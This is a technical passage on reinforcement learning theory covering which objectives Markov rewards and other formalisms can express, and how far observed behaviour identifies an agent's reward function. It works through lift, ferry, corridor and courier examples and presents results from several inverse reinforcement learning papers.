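In another experiment, Abel and colleagues tested whether Bob can learn from a reward that the algorithm designed. They used the grid with the goal and the fire, where each move had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. Alice accepted two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, both policies move in a direction that can't end in the fire and rely on a slip to make progress. Bob learned with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, in 50 runs of 250 ten-step episodes.

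The learner quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward, but with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its policy stayed slightly different from both acceptable ones. Abel and colleagues point out that neither result is better in itself, because the two rewards express different objectives. The comparison also favours the designed reward, since the algorithm that designed it was given the acceptable policies and the score measured how closely the learner matched them.

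### One reward for several environments

If Alice doesn't know which of several environments Bob will face, she can put the constraints for all of them into a single linear program. But even if each environment has a reward function that works for the task, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them.

Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments. In the first, action $a$ keeps Bob where he is and $b$ moves him to the other state. In the second, the two effects are swapped. Alice wants Bob to take $a$ in the left state and $b$ in the right state. In the first environment, this policy takes Bob to the left state and keeps him there, so a reward that depends only on the state must favour the left. In the second, it takes him to the right state and keeps him there, so the reward must favour the right.

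Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will be in. For this task, though, she can avoid the problem by rewarding actions, because a reward of 1 for each prescribed action works in both environments. They suspect similar cases exist for rewards that depend on the state and action, and one is easy to find for policy orderings. Suppose Alice ranks $aa$ first, $ab$ and $ba$ equal second, and $bb$ last. In the alternating environment, the left state has twice the weight of the right one, so playing $a$ instead of $b$ must earn twice as much extra on the right as on the left. If Bob instead moves to the right state after his first step and stays there, both states have a weight of 1, and the extra reward must be the same in both. No single reward function meets both conditions. Designers who want ties or exact trade-offs between policies therefore need to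 know the dynamics, even when they can reward actions directly.

### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

If a task has no Markov reward, Alice can look for another way to specify it. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms. The orderings rank all policies that depend only on the current state, including randomised ones. The paper compares orderings rather than sets of acceptable policies because such a set only divides policies into two classes, so any difference in expressive power that shows up in these sets also shows up in orderings.

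Two results from Subramani and colleagues show that some objectives can be expressed in other common formalisms but not with discounted Markov rewards. Suppose Bob lives in a garden with a gate that locks behind him, and leaves with probability $q$ at each step. He is certain to leave eventually unless $q=0$, so the temporal-logic formula "always in the garden" is true with probability 1 when $q=0$ and with probability 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 for each step in the garden, averaged over the long run, gives the same ranking. A discounted Markov reward can't, because its return changes continuously with $q$. If all policies with $q>0$ have the same return, the policy with $q=0$ must have that return too. They also show that reward machines have the same limitation, so adding a finite memory doesn't solve the problem.

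A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so in a deterministic environment it can sort deterministic policies into only two classes. A Markov reward function can rank three policies by giving them three different rewards.

The other separation concerns utility functions over complete histories, which also appear among the 17. Suppose Alice wants Bob to take the ferry at least half the time and doesn't mind how much more often he takes it. She can express this by applying a step function to the expected return, which gives 1 if the return is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. But no utility function over histories produces this ordering, because it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Under any such function, if taking the ferry 60% of the time is as good as taking it 90% of the time, the ferry and the alternative must have the same utility, so taking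 it 40% of the time is just as good.

Whether Alice applies the function before or after averaging makes a big difference. Subramani and colleagues prove that if she applies an arbitrary function to the return of each history and then takes the average, she can express exactly what utility functions over histories can. They choose rewards that give every history a different return. For example, if $a$ earns 1, $b$ earns 2 and the discount factor is 0.1, a history that begins $a,b,b,a$ has a return that begins 1.221. The digits identify the whole history, so the function can assign it whatever utility Alice likes. As they acknowledge, this relies on infinite precision, which no computer has.

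None of the 17 formalisms is the best choice in practice. Five of them can each express some ordering of policies that none of the other four can: Markov rewards with a function applied after averaging, reward machines, temporal logic, long-run averages, and rewards that include a term for how the policy randomises. The more expressive formalisms are probably too hard to optimise in general, although Subramani and colleagues didn't study this. Only the two formalisms that score or rank policies directly can express a preference between policies that differ just in what they do in states they never reach. The other 15 depend only on the lottery over trajectories that a policy produces.

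The hierarchy of formalisms could also change if policies can depend on history. For example, a reward machine can then give different returns to two policies that visit every state and action equally often. So an ordering based on discounted visits, which is near the top of the hierarchy for memoryless policies, can no longer express everything that reward machines can. The negative results still hold, because adding policies doesn't let a formalism produce an ordering over memoryless policies that it couldn't produce before.

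### Several rewards with minimum levels

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) works out which sets of acceptable policies several Markov rewards can jointly specify. Each reward has a minimum expected return, and a policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum.

Two reward functions are enough to separate $\{ab, ba\}$ from the other policies. Playing $b$ earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second, and playing $a$ earns 0 under both. A policy is acceptable if its discounted return is at least 2 under the first and at least −8 under the second, which means that the discounted number of $b$'s must be between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9 in the alternating environment, this number is 0 for $aa$, about 4.7 for $ab$, about 5.3 for $ba$ and 10 for $bb$, so only $ab$ and $ba$ are acceptable.

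The visit weights $\rho_\pi$ of a policy can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The points that meet a reward's minimum are then those on one side of a flat boundary. A single reward with a minimum can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no mixture of acceptable points is also a mixture of unacceptable points. The set $\{ab, ba\}$ fails this condition because the point halfway between $ab$ and $ba$ is also halfway between $aa$ and $bb$. If Alice can use as many rewards as she likes, each with its own minimum, the condition weakens to requiring that no unacceptable point be a mixture of acceptable ones.

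Deterministic policies always meet this weaker condition, because they are corners of the region that all policies occupy, and a corner is never a mixture of other points. Miura concludes that several rewards together can realise any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy has the same visit weights as an unacceptable one. That proviso excludes Abel and colleagues' example with the unreached state.

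The number of rewards may be large, since the proof uses up to one for each unacceptable policy. With four states, three actions and two acceptable policies, that could mean 79 rewards. The method also gives Bob no reason to prefer one acceptable policy to another.

A further limitation applies if Bob can randomise. Any policy whose visit weights are a mixture of those of $ab$ and $ba$ must also pass, whichever rewards Alice chooses. One such policy chooses between $a$ and $b$ by a fair coin flip in each state. Its expected discounted count of $b$ is 5, which is between 2 and 8, but half the time it takes the same action on the right as it last took on the left.

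## What behaviour reveals about the reward behind it

Alice started with the policies she wanted and looked for a reward function to match. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer looks for the reward function that an agent already has. Many reward functions lead to the same policy, so the observer can't expect a single answer. How much the answers can differ depends on how the agent turns rewards into choices and on what the observer sees.

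### Two reward functions, one policy

Suppose an agent rides a lift between two floors. At each step it presses "up", which puts it on the top floor for the next step, or "down", which puts it on the ground floor. Its discount factor is ½, and it follows a softmax policy with $\beta=1$. Its reward might be a *floor reward*, given for being on the top floor, or a *button reward*, given for pressing "up".

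| | Ground floor, up | Ground floor, down | Top floor, up | Top floor, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor reward | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Button reward | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

(The exact numbers are $2\ln 3$ and $\ln 3$.)

With the floor reward, being on the top floor is worth 2.2 more than being on the ground floor, because the agent receives 2.2 more there and then has the same two options. Pressing "up" brings this advantage one step later, so it is worth ½ × 2.2 = 1.1 more than pressing "down". With the button reward, the floors are equally good, and "up" is worth 1.1 more because pressing it gives a reward of 1.1. Softmax choice turns a difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ into odds of 3 to 1, so the agent presses "up" 75% of the time on either floor with either reward function. An observer therefore can't learn which reward function the agent has by watching it use this lift for longer.

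The two reward functions differ by potential shaping. If the top floor has a potential of 2.2 and the ground floor 0, shaping adds 1.1 for every press of "up" and subtracts 2.2 from every reward on the top floor, which turns the floor reward into the button reward.

### What each kind of observation leaves open

The three changes from the first section that preserve the policy ordering matter again here: positive scaling, potential shaping, and *redistribution over next states*, which keeps each action's expected reward the same. (Redistribution can also change the rewards of impossible transitions freely.) A fourth kind, an *optimality-preserving change*, keeps only the optimal policies the same. It replaces $R$ with any $R'$ for which some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

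$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\right]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was an optimal action in $s$ under $R$.

The function $\Psi$ is the value function of the new reward. We can choose any $\Psi$ and then make the bad actions as bad as we like. An exact maximiser in the lift always presses "up". If we set $\Psi=0$ and give "up" a reward of 0, this policy fits a reward of −0.01 for "down" and also a reward of −1,000.

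Skalse and colleagues proved which changes to the reward function each kind of observation cannot rule out. Their results assume unlimited data, a single environment and, for the noisy choices, a known $\beta$. A *fragment* is a finite piece of a trajectory. A noisy comparison follows the softmax rule, so the person comparing picks the trajectory with the higher return more often, but not always.

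| What the observer sees | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any optimality-preserving change |
| A softmax policy | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
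| Exact comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes in the row above and positive scaling |
| Exact comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly the changes in the row above |

If the observer doesn't know $\beta$, a softmax policy also can't reveal whether the reward has been scaled by a positive constant. The changes to the reward that the observer can't detect are then the same ones that preserve the policy ordering. A softmax agent's behaviour therefore determines how its reward function ranks all policies, including those the agent would never follow, whereas an exact maximiser's behaviour determines only which policies are optimal. The softmax agent's behaviour reveals more because the agent makes mistakes, and makes worse ones less often.

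Noise helps in comparisons for the same reason. If someone picks one trajectory over another three times out of four, the returns differ by $(\ln 3)/\beta$. If they always pick the better one, the observer learns the order but not the size of the difference. The order isn't enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes depend on chance. The two travellers, for example, ranked ferry, train and bus alike but disagreed about a gamble. The observer must know the exact form of the noise to benefit from it, and Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise don't have this advantage.

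The first two rows assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. Someone who only watches the agent act doesn't learn what it would do in states it never visits. A softmax agent eventually visits every reachable state, but an exact maximiser may avoid most of them. The rewards in those states can then be almost anything, as long as they don't make it attractive to leave the usual path.

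Limited data also introduces estimation error. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for softmax agents whose rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number $n$ of demonstrations grows. This measure of error excludes differences that don't affect behaviour. More demonstrations improve the estimate of the policy but don't reduce the ambiguity in the table.

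### Softmax choices fix the reward up to a function of state

For softmax agents that value the entropy bonus, the result in the table has a short derivation. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward averaged over next states, and let $\beta=1$. The logarithmic reward $\log\pi$ is then $r$ plus potential shaping with the agent's value function $V$ as the potential, as van der Laan and colleagues showed, so

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s,a\right].$$

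The observer knows everything on the right except $V$, and every choice of $V$ gives a reward function that produces $\pi$. It follows that two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ have the same softmax policy if and only if there is a function $\Phi$ such that

$$r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)=\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\right].$$

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits this theorem to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economic models with random shocks, and to Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch, who gave the version for reinforcement learning in 2021. For example, with ten states and four actions, there are 40 average rewards. The policy supplies 30 independent numbers, so the ten values of $V$ remain free.

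People often summarise the theorem by saying that behaviour fixes the reward up to a function of state. More precisely, we can add a function of state to the reward without changing behaviour if we also subtract the discounted expected value of the same function at the next state. Without the subtraction, behaviour can change. For example, if we only add 2.2 to the button reward on the top floor, the agent presses "up" 90% of the time instead of 75%.

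The observer needs another assumption to get a single answer. Economists often assume they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. Kang's example is John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, where the anchor action is replacing the engine and its cost is part of the model. If the anchor action's reward is 0, the formula for $r(s,a)$ becomes an equation for $V$ with exactly one bounded solution, which determines the remaining rewards. In the lift example, setting the reward for "down" to 0 gives the button reward.

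Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. In the lift, this gives the floor reward, up to a constant. So two standard assumptions give different reward functions for the same behaviour, and we can't tell from the behaviour which assumption is right. Within one environment, the anchor is a normalisation and not a restriction, as Kang says, since any softmax policy has a reward function that satisfies it. But if the agent really has the floor reward, pressing "down" on the top floor earns 2.2, so the anchored reward function is wrong.

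*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) lets the observer anchor the reward with its average in each state under any chosen policy, instead of the reward of a single action. In medicine, for example, records of patients' outcomes under standard care could provide these averages. The method estimates $\log\pi$ from the observed choices, then evaluates the chosen policy using $\log\pi$ minus the known averages as the reward. It uses the result to calculate the unique reward function that fits the observed choices and the known averages.

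The same paper proves that all the fitting reward functions, including the logarithmic one, give the same differences in expected return between policies as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay fixed. If an agent starts on the ground floor, the floor reward gives a return of 0 + 1.1 + 0.55 + … = 2.2 for always pressing "up" and 0 for always pressing "down". The button reward gives 1.1 + 0.55 + … = 2.2 for "up" and 0 for "down". If the agent starts on the top floor, the floor reward adds 2.2 to both returns, so the difference is still 2.2.

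### A second environment or discount factor

If the lift breaks and goes to a random floor whatever the agent presses, the two reward functions lead to different behaviour. An agent with the floor reward has no reason to prefer either button, so it presses each half the time. An agent with the button reward still presses "up" 75% of the time.

We can use the theorem to see how much the second environment settles. (The calculations in this part are this reference's own, except where they name a source.) Suppose the agent has the same $r(s,a)$ in both environments, and write $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ for averages under the two sets of dynamics. A rival reward function $r'$ fits the behaviour in both only if there are functions $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ such that

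$$r'(s,a)-r(s,a)=\Phi_1(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_1[\Phi_1(s')\mid s,a]=\Phi_2(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_2[\Phi_2(s')\mid s,a].$$

In the broken lift, the button doesn't affect the next floor, so the expression with $\Phi_2$ doesn't depend on the button. The expression with $\Phi_1$ therefore can't depend on it either. In the working lift, the button decides the next floor, so $\Phi_1$ must have the same value on both floors. The two reward functions then differ by the same constant for every floor and button. Observing behaviour can't determine this constant, because adding a constant to every reward never changes a choice in an environment that runs forever.

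A second discount factor works similarly. Suppose the lift works and the agent's discount factor rises from ½ to 0.9. With the floor reward, "up" is now worth 0.9 × 2.2 ≈ 2 more than "down", so the agent presses "up" 88% of the time, but with the button reward it still does so 75% of the time. The same argument, with two discount factors in place of two sets of dynamics, again leaves only a constant in the reward undetermined.

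Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing that combining environments can reduce the ambiguity. However, the environments have to differ in the effects of the agent's actions. For example, two broken lifts might visit the floors in different proportions, but the agent has no influence over where either one goes, so we can't infer from its choices how much it likes each floor.

A deadline can also provide the needed variation. At the last step an agent has no future to plan for, so its choice depends only on the immediate reward. An agent with the floor reward then presses either button with equal probability, while an agent with the button reward behaves as before. This relies on the reward staying the same over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that can change from step to step. $V$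 can then be any function of the state and the step, so behaviour at the deadline doesn't by itself show which reward the agent has. The paper therefore looks for the reward function that changes as few times as possible, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it.

Rewards that depend on the next state are harder to infer from behaviour, because their averages change with the dynamics. In the first section, a ferry that was late half the time had an average reward of 10. The reward could be 20 when on time and 0 when late, 10 in both cases, or 0 when on time and 20 when late. If the ferry becomes late 80% of the time, the average becomes 4, 10 or 16. Skalse and colleagues prove that in the worst case, behaviour in one environment puts no limit on the average reward of any action whose transition probabilities have changed. With two possible next states, the averages under two timetables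 with different chances of lateness are enough to find both rewards, but each additional next state requires another timetable.

### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent plans. But the observer has to make an assumption about this, as with the beginner at chess, and the assumption may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward function always has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, the same policy ordering.

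Two kinds of softmax agent are treated separately. A plain softmax agent compares actions as if it would act optimally after the current step. A softmax agent with an entropy bonus takes into account that it will keep randomising, and values doing so.

| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the policy ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | Any real agent that sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
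| Softmax with entropy bonus | At least a wrong weight on the bonus | A wrong weight on the bonus |
| Exact maximisation | None | None |

An observer who assumes the plain softmax model can be quite wrong about how the agent chooses and still identify the optimal policies. Suppose the agent takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The observer still finds the optimal policy, since the best action is also the most frequent one. But they will conclude that all the other actions are equally good, because the agent takes them equally often.

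An observer can misread the reward of an agent with an entropy bonus, because the bonus can make the agent favour an inferior option. Suppose one road leads to an inn with a single dish worth 10, and another leads to a market with a hundred dishes worth 9 each. At $\beta=1$ and without discounting, the market is worth $9+\ln 100\approx 13.6$ to this agent, so it chooses the market about 37 times as often as the inn. An observer who assumes plain softmax choice concludes that a dish at the market is worth 3.6 more than the dish at the inn, although it is worth 1 less.

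None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics, except in trivial cases such as an environment where actions don't affect the next state. Skalse and Abate find the result for the discount factor surprising because researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily.

In the lift example, the agent's true discount factor is ½, but the observer assumes 0.9. The theorem for softmax agents lets the observer add shaping with any potential, computed with 0.9. Suppose they start from $\log\pi$ and choose a potential of −10 for the top floor and 0 for the ground floor. The resulting reward function fits the 75% exactly if the discount factor is 0.9. With the true factor of ½, the shaping no longer cancels and leaves a penalty of (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 for every press of "up". The penalty outweighs the 1.1 in favour of "up", so the optimal policy is to press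 "down".

Skalse and Abate expect a small error in the discount factor to do only a little damage, though they leave the question open. In the lift example, the damage depends on which reward function the observer picks from those that fit the behaviour. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.51 instead of ½, the optimal policy changes only when the top floor's potential is more than about 110 below the ground floor's. An observer who avoids needlessly large rewards is therefore fairly safe, but reward functions with such large rewards fit the behaviour just as well.

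People depart from all three models. Skalse and Abate (2024) cite evidence that people discount hyperbolically, so no single discount factor describes them, and that their choices are sensitive to risk. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a misspecified planner led to large errors in the inferred reward, while a more accurate planner led to smaller ones. More realistic models therefore help, but an observer who needs exactly the right policy ordering can tolerate almost no error in the model.

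### Rewards and utilities with a memory

An agent's choices may also depend on its past. If the reward comes from a reward machine, the observer has to infer the machine's memory as well as its rewards. If the agent behaves differently after two histories that end in the same environment state, it must remember something about them. But renaming the machine's states or adding duplicates of them doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

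When the reward comes from a reward machine, potential shaping can also depend on the machine's state. In the two-step case, the three reward functions, one for each reference policy, produce identical behaviour although they reward different first steps. So the observer can at best infer a class of equivalent reward machines.

An agent's attitude to risk can also make its behaviour depend on past rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this. They therefore model the agent as maximising the expected value of $U(G)$, where $G$ is the undiscounted sum of its rewards and $U$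 is an increasing function. The reward function describes the task, and $U$ describes the attitude to risk. If $U$ is a straight line, the agent is neutral about risk and maximises the ordinary expected return.

They assume that the observer knows the reward function and only has to find $U$. Each observed choice then gives an inequality. If the gamble pays €150 half the time, the two choices above imply

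$$U(50)\ge\tfrac12\,U(0)+\tfrac12\,U(150),\qquad \tfrac12\,U(1000)+\tfrac12\,U(1150)\ge U(1050).$$

The utility functions that make the observed policy optimal form what Lazzati and Metelli call the *feasible set*, which can be large. For example, if $U(0)=0$ and $U(150)=200$, the first choice shows only that $U(50)$ is at least 100. $U(50)$ must also be below 200 because $U$ is increasing.

The ambiguity matters when the agent faces new odds. If the chance of winning rises to 60%, the gamble's expected utility is 120. A person with $U(50)=110$ now gambles, while a person with $U(50)=150$ still takes the €50, even though both chose the same option before. Lazzati and Metelli prove that predictions can fail in this way when the transition dynamics or the rewards change.

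They also show that watching the agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity. In this example, the observer can vary the chance of winning until the person switches. If that happens at 65%, $U(50)$ is 0.65 × 200 = 130. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same break-even probability to construct a utility function, but here the observer finds it by changing the environment instead of asking the person. The environments must involve chance, because if every action has a certain outcome, maximising $U(G)$ is the same as maximising $G$, and behaviour carries no information about $U$.

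The problem is harder when the observer doesn't know the rewards, because someone who turns down the gamble may be averse to risk, or may simply dislike gambling and give it a lower reward. Lazzati and Metelli leave inferring both the utility function and the reward function to later work.

### Comparisons that mix goals with beliefs

According to the table of Skalse and colleagues' results, noisy comparisons of fragments are the most informative observations, because they determine every reward that could matter. This result assumes that people judge a fragment only by the rewards in it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone comparing two fragments of chess games will prefer the one that ends with the stronger position, even if neither contains a win.

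A simplified version of their main example shows the problem. A robot stands in cell 2 of a seven-cell corridor and should reach the treasure in cell 7 quickly, so each step gives a reward of −1. In clip A it takes one step left, to cell 1, and in clip B it takes two steps right, to cell 4. A person will prefer B if they think the corridor ends at cell 1, but A if they think it wraps around, so that a step left from cell 1 leads to cell 7.

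Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways of scoring a clip. The *partial return* adds up its rewards. The *bootstrapped return* also adds the person's estimate of the future return from the final state. The *cumulative advantage* adds up how much each step falls short of the best available one. (The treasure is worth the same in every case, so the scores below leave it out.)

| | A, corridor ends | B, corridor ends | A, corridor wraps | B, corridor wraps |
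|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return | −7 | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The partial return ranks A higher whatever the person believes, only because A is shorter. The other two scores give the same ranking as each other here, because when each move has only one possible outcome, the cumulative advantage is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state. The two therefore always rank clips with the same starting state the same way. But a learner concludes different things from the choices depending on which of these two scores it uses.

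Suppose the corridor ends at cell 1, but the person believes it wraps around and so picks A. A learner that uses the cumulative advantage and has a correct map infers from the choice that going left really is the better move. It can explain this only by assigning a large reward to something on the left that the person never wanted.

A learner that uses the bootstrapped return estimates two functions, the rewards $r$ and the person's forecasts $V$. It can find $V$ by asking the person to compare clips of length zero, which are single states. The person values being in cell 1 at −1 and the clip that steps from cell 2 to cell 1 at −2, so the reward for the step is −1, which is correct. The false belief about the corridor ends up in $V$, which the learner can replace with its own forecasts.

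Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this under two assumptions. First, the person's preferences over complete futures come from some reward function, with later rewards counting as much as earlier ones. Second, the person judges a clip by the future they imagine after it. That future need not be realistic, but the person must always imagine it using the same idea of how the agent acts and how the world responds, and under that idea the starting point must make no difference in the long run. Some pair $(r,V)$ then matches all of the person's choices between clips, and in any such pair $r$ expresses the person's real goal.

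The bootstrapped model is also the safer choice when the observer doesn't know how people compare clips. If people look only at the rewards in a clip, the model still fits, with $V=0$. But if they also count rewards they expect after the clip, a learner that uses the partial return will treat those anticipated rewards as real ones. Marklund and Van Roy point to experiments by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017 in which this happened. In chess, such a learner might assign reward to capturing the queen itself, although the person only wanted to win.

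Separating goals from beliefs depends on which clips people compare. If both clips always start in the same state, the learner can't tell from the choices how the person values different starting states. In that case, if moves have deterministic outcomes, the learner can find $r$ only up to undiscounted potential shaping. The theorem also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same. Someone who watches a clip of the robot bumping into the wall at cell 1 will change their forecasts, and no single $V$ fits their choices both before and after.

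## Whether the translated agent acts like the original

Once an observer has inferred a reward function from an agent's policy, they can give it to a new agent. The original reward function has then led to a policy, an inferred reward function, and a new policy. Whether the new agent acts like the original depends on the original's planner and on what has changed in the meantime.

### The round trip when nothing changes

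Suppose the original is a softmax agent with a known $\beta$, and the observer knows its policy in every state. A new agent with the same planner will have exactly the same policy under any reward function that fits this policy, such as the logarithm of the action probabilities. As the previous section explained, the recovered reward function also has the right policy ordering. But it may rank lotteries over histories differently than the original does, because the policy doesn't show whether the agent minds a late ferry more than a punctual one.

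Less survives if the original maximises exactly:

| What the observer sees | Shares an optimal policy | Same optimal policies | Same policy ordering | Same ranking of lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A softmax policy | yes | yes | yes | not in general |
| All optimal actions | yes | yes | not in general | not in general |
| Only some of the optimal actions | yes | not in general | not in general | not in general |

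In the last row, the observer has to allow for options that the agent never takes but that are just as good as the one it does take. Suppose a traveller always takes the ferry and has $U_1$ from the first section, which assigns 10 to the ferry, 6 to the train and 0 to the bus. This behaviour also fits $U_2$, which assigns the ferry and the train equal utility. But a new traveller with $U_2$ may take the train, which is worth only 6 under $U_1$.

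### A different planner

Softmax agents make mistakes that their imitators may not want to copy. The reward function recovered from a softmax policy ranks policies in the same order as the original reward function, so an exact maximiser can use it to find a policy that is optimal under the original.

For example, the entropy bonus made the agent in the previous section prefer a market with a hundred dishes worth 9 each to an inn with one dish worth 10. Its logarithmic rewards are −3.63 for the road to the inn and 0 for the only dish there, for a total of −3.63. They are −0.03 for the road to the market and −4.61 for each dish there, so going to the market and choosing a dish totals −4.63. An exact maximiser therefore goes to the inn, which is better by 1, as it was in the original rewards. Someone who copied the agent's most frequent choice would have gone to the market.

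Translating from an exact maximiser to a softmax agent is less reliable. $U_3$ assigns 10 to the ferry, 0 to the train and 6 to the bus, so it fits the behaviour of an exact maximiser of $U_1$, who always takes the ferry. At $\beta=0.5$, a softmax traveller with $U_3$ takes the bus on 12% of trips and the train on 0.6%. With $U_1$, the two percentages would be swapped.

### When a road closes

The translated agent is less likely to keep acting like the original if the transition dynamics change. Suppose a courier at a fork can reach the town in one step by a short road or in three steps by a detour. Every step that starts outside the town has a reward of −2, and nothing after arrival matters. The courier has a discount factor of 0.9 and follows a softmax policy with an entropy bonus and $\beta=1$.

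The short road is worth −2 and the detour is worth −2 − 1.8 − 1.62 = −5.42, so the courier takes the short road 97% of the time. The logarithmic reward is therefore −0.03 for the short road, −3.45 for the first step of the detour, and 0 for the detour's remaining steps, where only one action is possible.

Then a landslide blocks the short road. Trying it now uses up a step and leaves the courier at the fork. With the original reward, the value $V$ of being at the fork satisfies

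$$V=\log\left(e^{-2+0.9V}+e^{-5.42}\right),$$

which gives $V\approx-5.16$. The courier now tries the short road only 23% of the time.

With the logarithmic reward, the value of every state is still 0 wherever the actions lead, because the old action probabilities add up to 1. A softmax agent with this reward and the same $\beta$ therefore repeats the old action probabilities in *every* environment with the same states and actions.

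| Reward function | Tries the short road before the landslide | Tries it after the landslide | Average failed attempts per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 23% | 0.3 |
| Logarithmic | 97% | 97% | 31 |

An exact maximiser with the logarithmic reward does even worse. Trying the blocked road forever has a return of −0.32, while taking the detour has a return of −3.45, so the maximiser never leaves the fork. With the original reward, trying the blocked road forever has a return of −20, and an exact maximiser takes the detour.

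*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that evaluating policies under new dynamics requires the exact reward. The observer can get it here by anchoring the recovered reward to values they know are correct. If they know that every step of the detour has a reward of −2, the formula from the previous section gives −2 for the short road, and a new courier adapts to the landslide. If they instead follow the common convention of setting the anchor action's reward to 0, the short road gets a reward of 3.42. The new courier then receives another 3.42 for each failed attempt and practically never takes the detour.

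Transport planners face this problem when they use observed journeys to predict the effects of a toll or a closure. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review models of how people choose routes and daily activities, and warn that a reward function can reproduce current behaviour without supporting such predictions. Predicting held-out journeys on the same network doesn't test whether the model has recovered people's real preferences. Tran and colleagues say that testing this requires an actual intervention or simulated data with known true parameters. They find that evidence from interventions and from transfer between networks is still limited.

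### How small a change is enough

Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the dynamics can do large damage. If the dynamics differ in even a single state, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart as possible in the new environment.

One example is a grid whose edges wrap around. The floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 3 for a straight move to the right and 0 for a diagonal one, while another gives −3 and 3. In both, moves to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed. On the slippery floor, both reward functions give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. On a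 dry floor every move is straight, so the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

The change can be tiny, as the example of the ferry that is late half the time shows. Adding 1,000 to the reward for a punctual ferry and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for a late one leaves the average reward the same. But if the ferry becomes late 51% of the time, these adjustments lower the average by 20, more than the ferry is worth to the traveller. With large enough adjustments, any change in the timetable has this effect.

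A different discount factor causes the same problem whenever actions affect the next state, because shaping cancels only at the discount factor used to construct it, as in the lift example. Skalse and Abate prove that even if the new discount factor is very close to the old one, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are again as far apart as possible.

Both theorems concern the worst case. An observer who has reason to rule out rewards of 1,000 for punctuality is in a better position.

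If the discount factor stays the same, potential shaping and positive scaling preserve the policy ordering under all dynamics. A few other changes do too. In an example from Skalse and Abate, one action in one state earns 1 if the agent stays there and ½ if it moves on, and everything else earns 0. Swapping the 1 and the ½ never changes the policy ordering, because under either reward function policies are ranked by how often they take this action, with later occasions counting for less. The swap does change the ranking of lotteries over histories, because it reverses whether staying or moving on earns more.

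### Inexact values and inexact observations

Armstrong's caution about exactly computed values matters when an agent can only estimate how good its actions are. If its estimates of $Q$ are off by at most $\varepsilon$, it may choose an action up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. Over an infinite run it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound holds for every reward function, but $\varepsilon$ may depend on which one the agent uses.

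In the lift from the previous section, the two buttons differ in value by 1.1. Shaping with a potential of 1,000 on the top floor lowers the value of both buttons there by 1,000 and leaves this difference unchanged. But if the agent's estimates are off by 1%, the errors are now about 10, enough to hide which button is better.

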